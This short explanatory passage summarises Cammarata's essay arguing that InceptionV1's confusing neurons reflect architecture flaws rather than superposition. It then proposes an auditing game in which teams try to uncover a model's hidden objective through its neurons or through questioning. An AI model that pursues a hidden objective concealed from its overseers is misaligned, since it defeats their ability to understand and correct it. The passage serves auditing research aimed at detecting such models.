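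Some researchers have become more optimistic about interpreting neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. He blames flaws in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. He finds that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He also says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

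If Cammarata is right, teams could divide up a network's own neurons instead of relying on dictionaries that vary from one run to the next. He calls his essay a working hypothesis. Even if people understood every neuron separately, they would still have to work out how the neurons interact. An auditing game would be a good test. One set of teams could study the neurons of a model with a hidden objective while another set could only question the model. The organizers could also include some models without hidden objectives.
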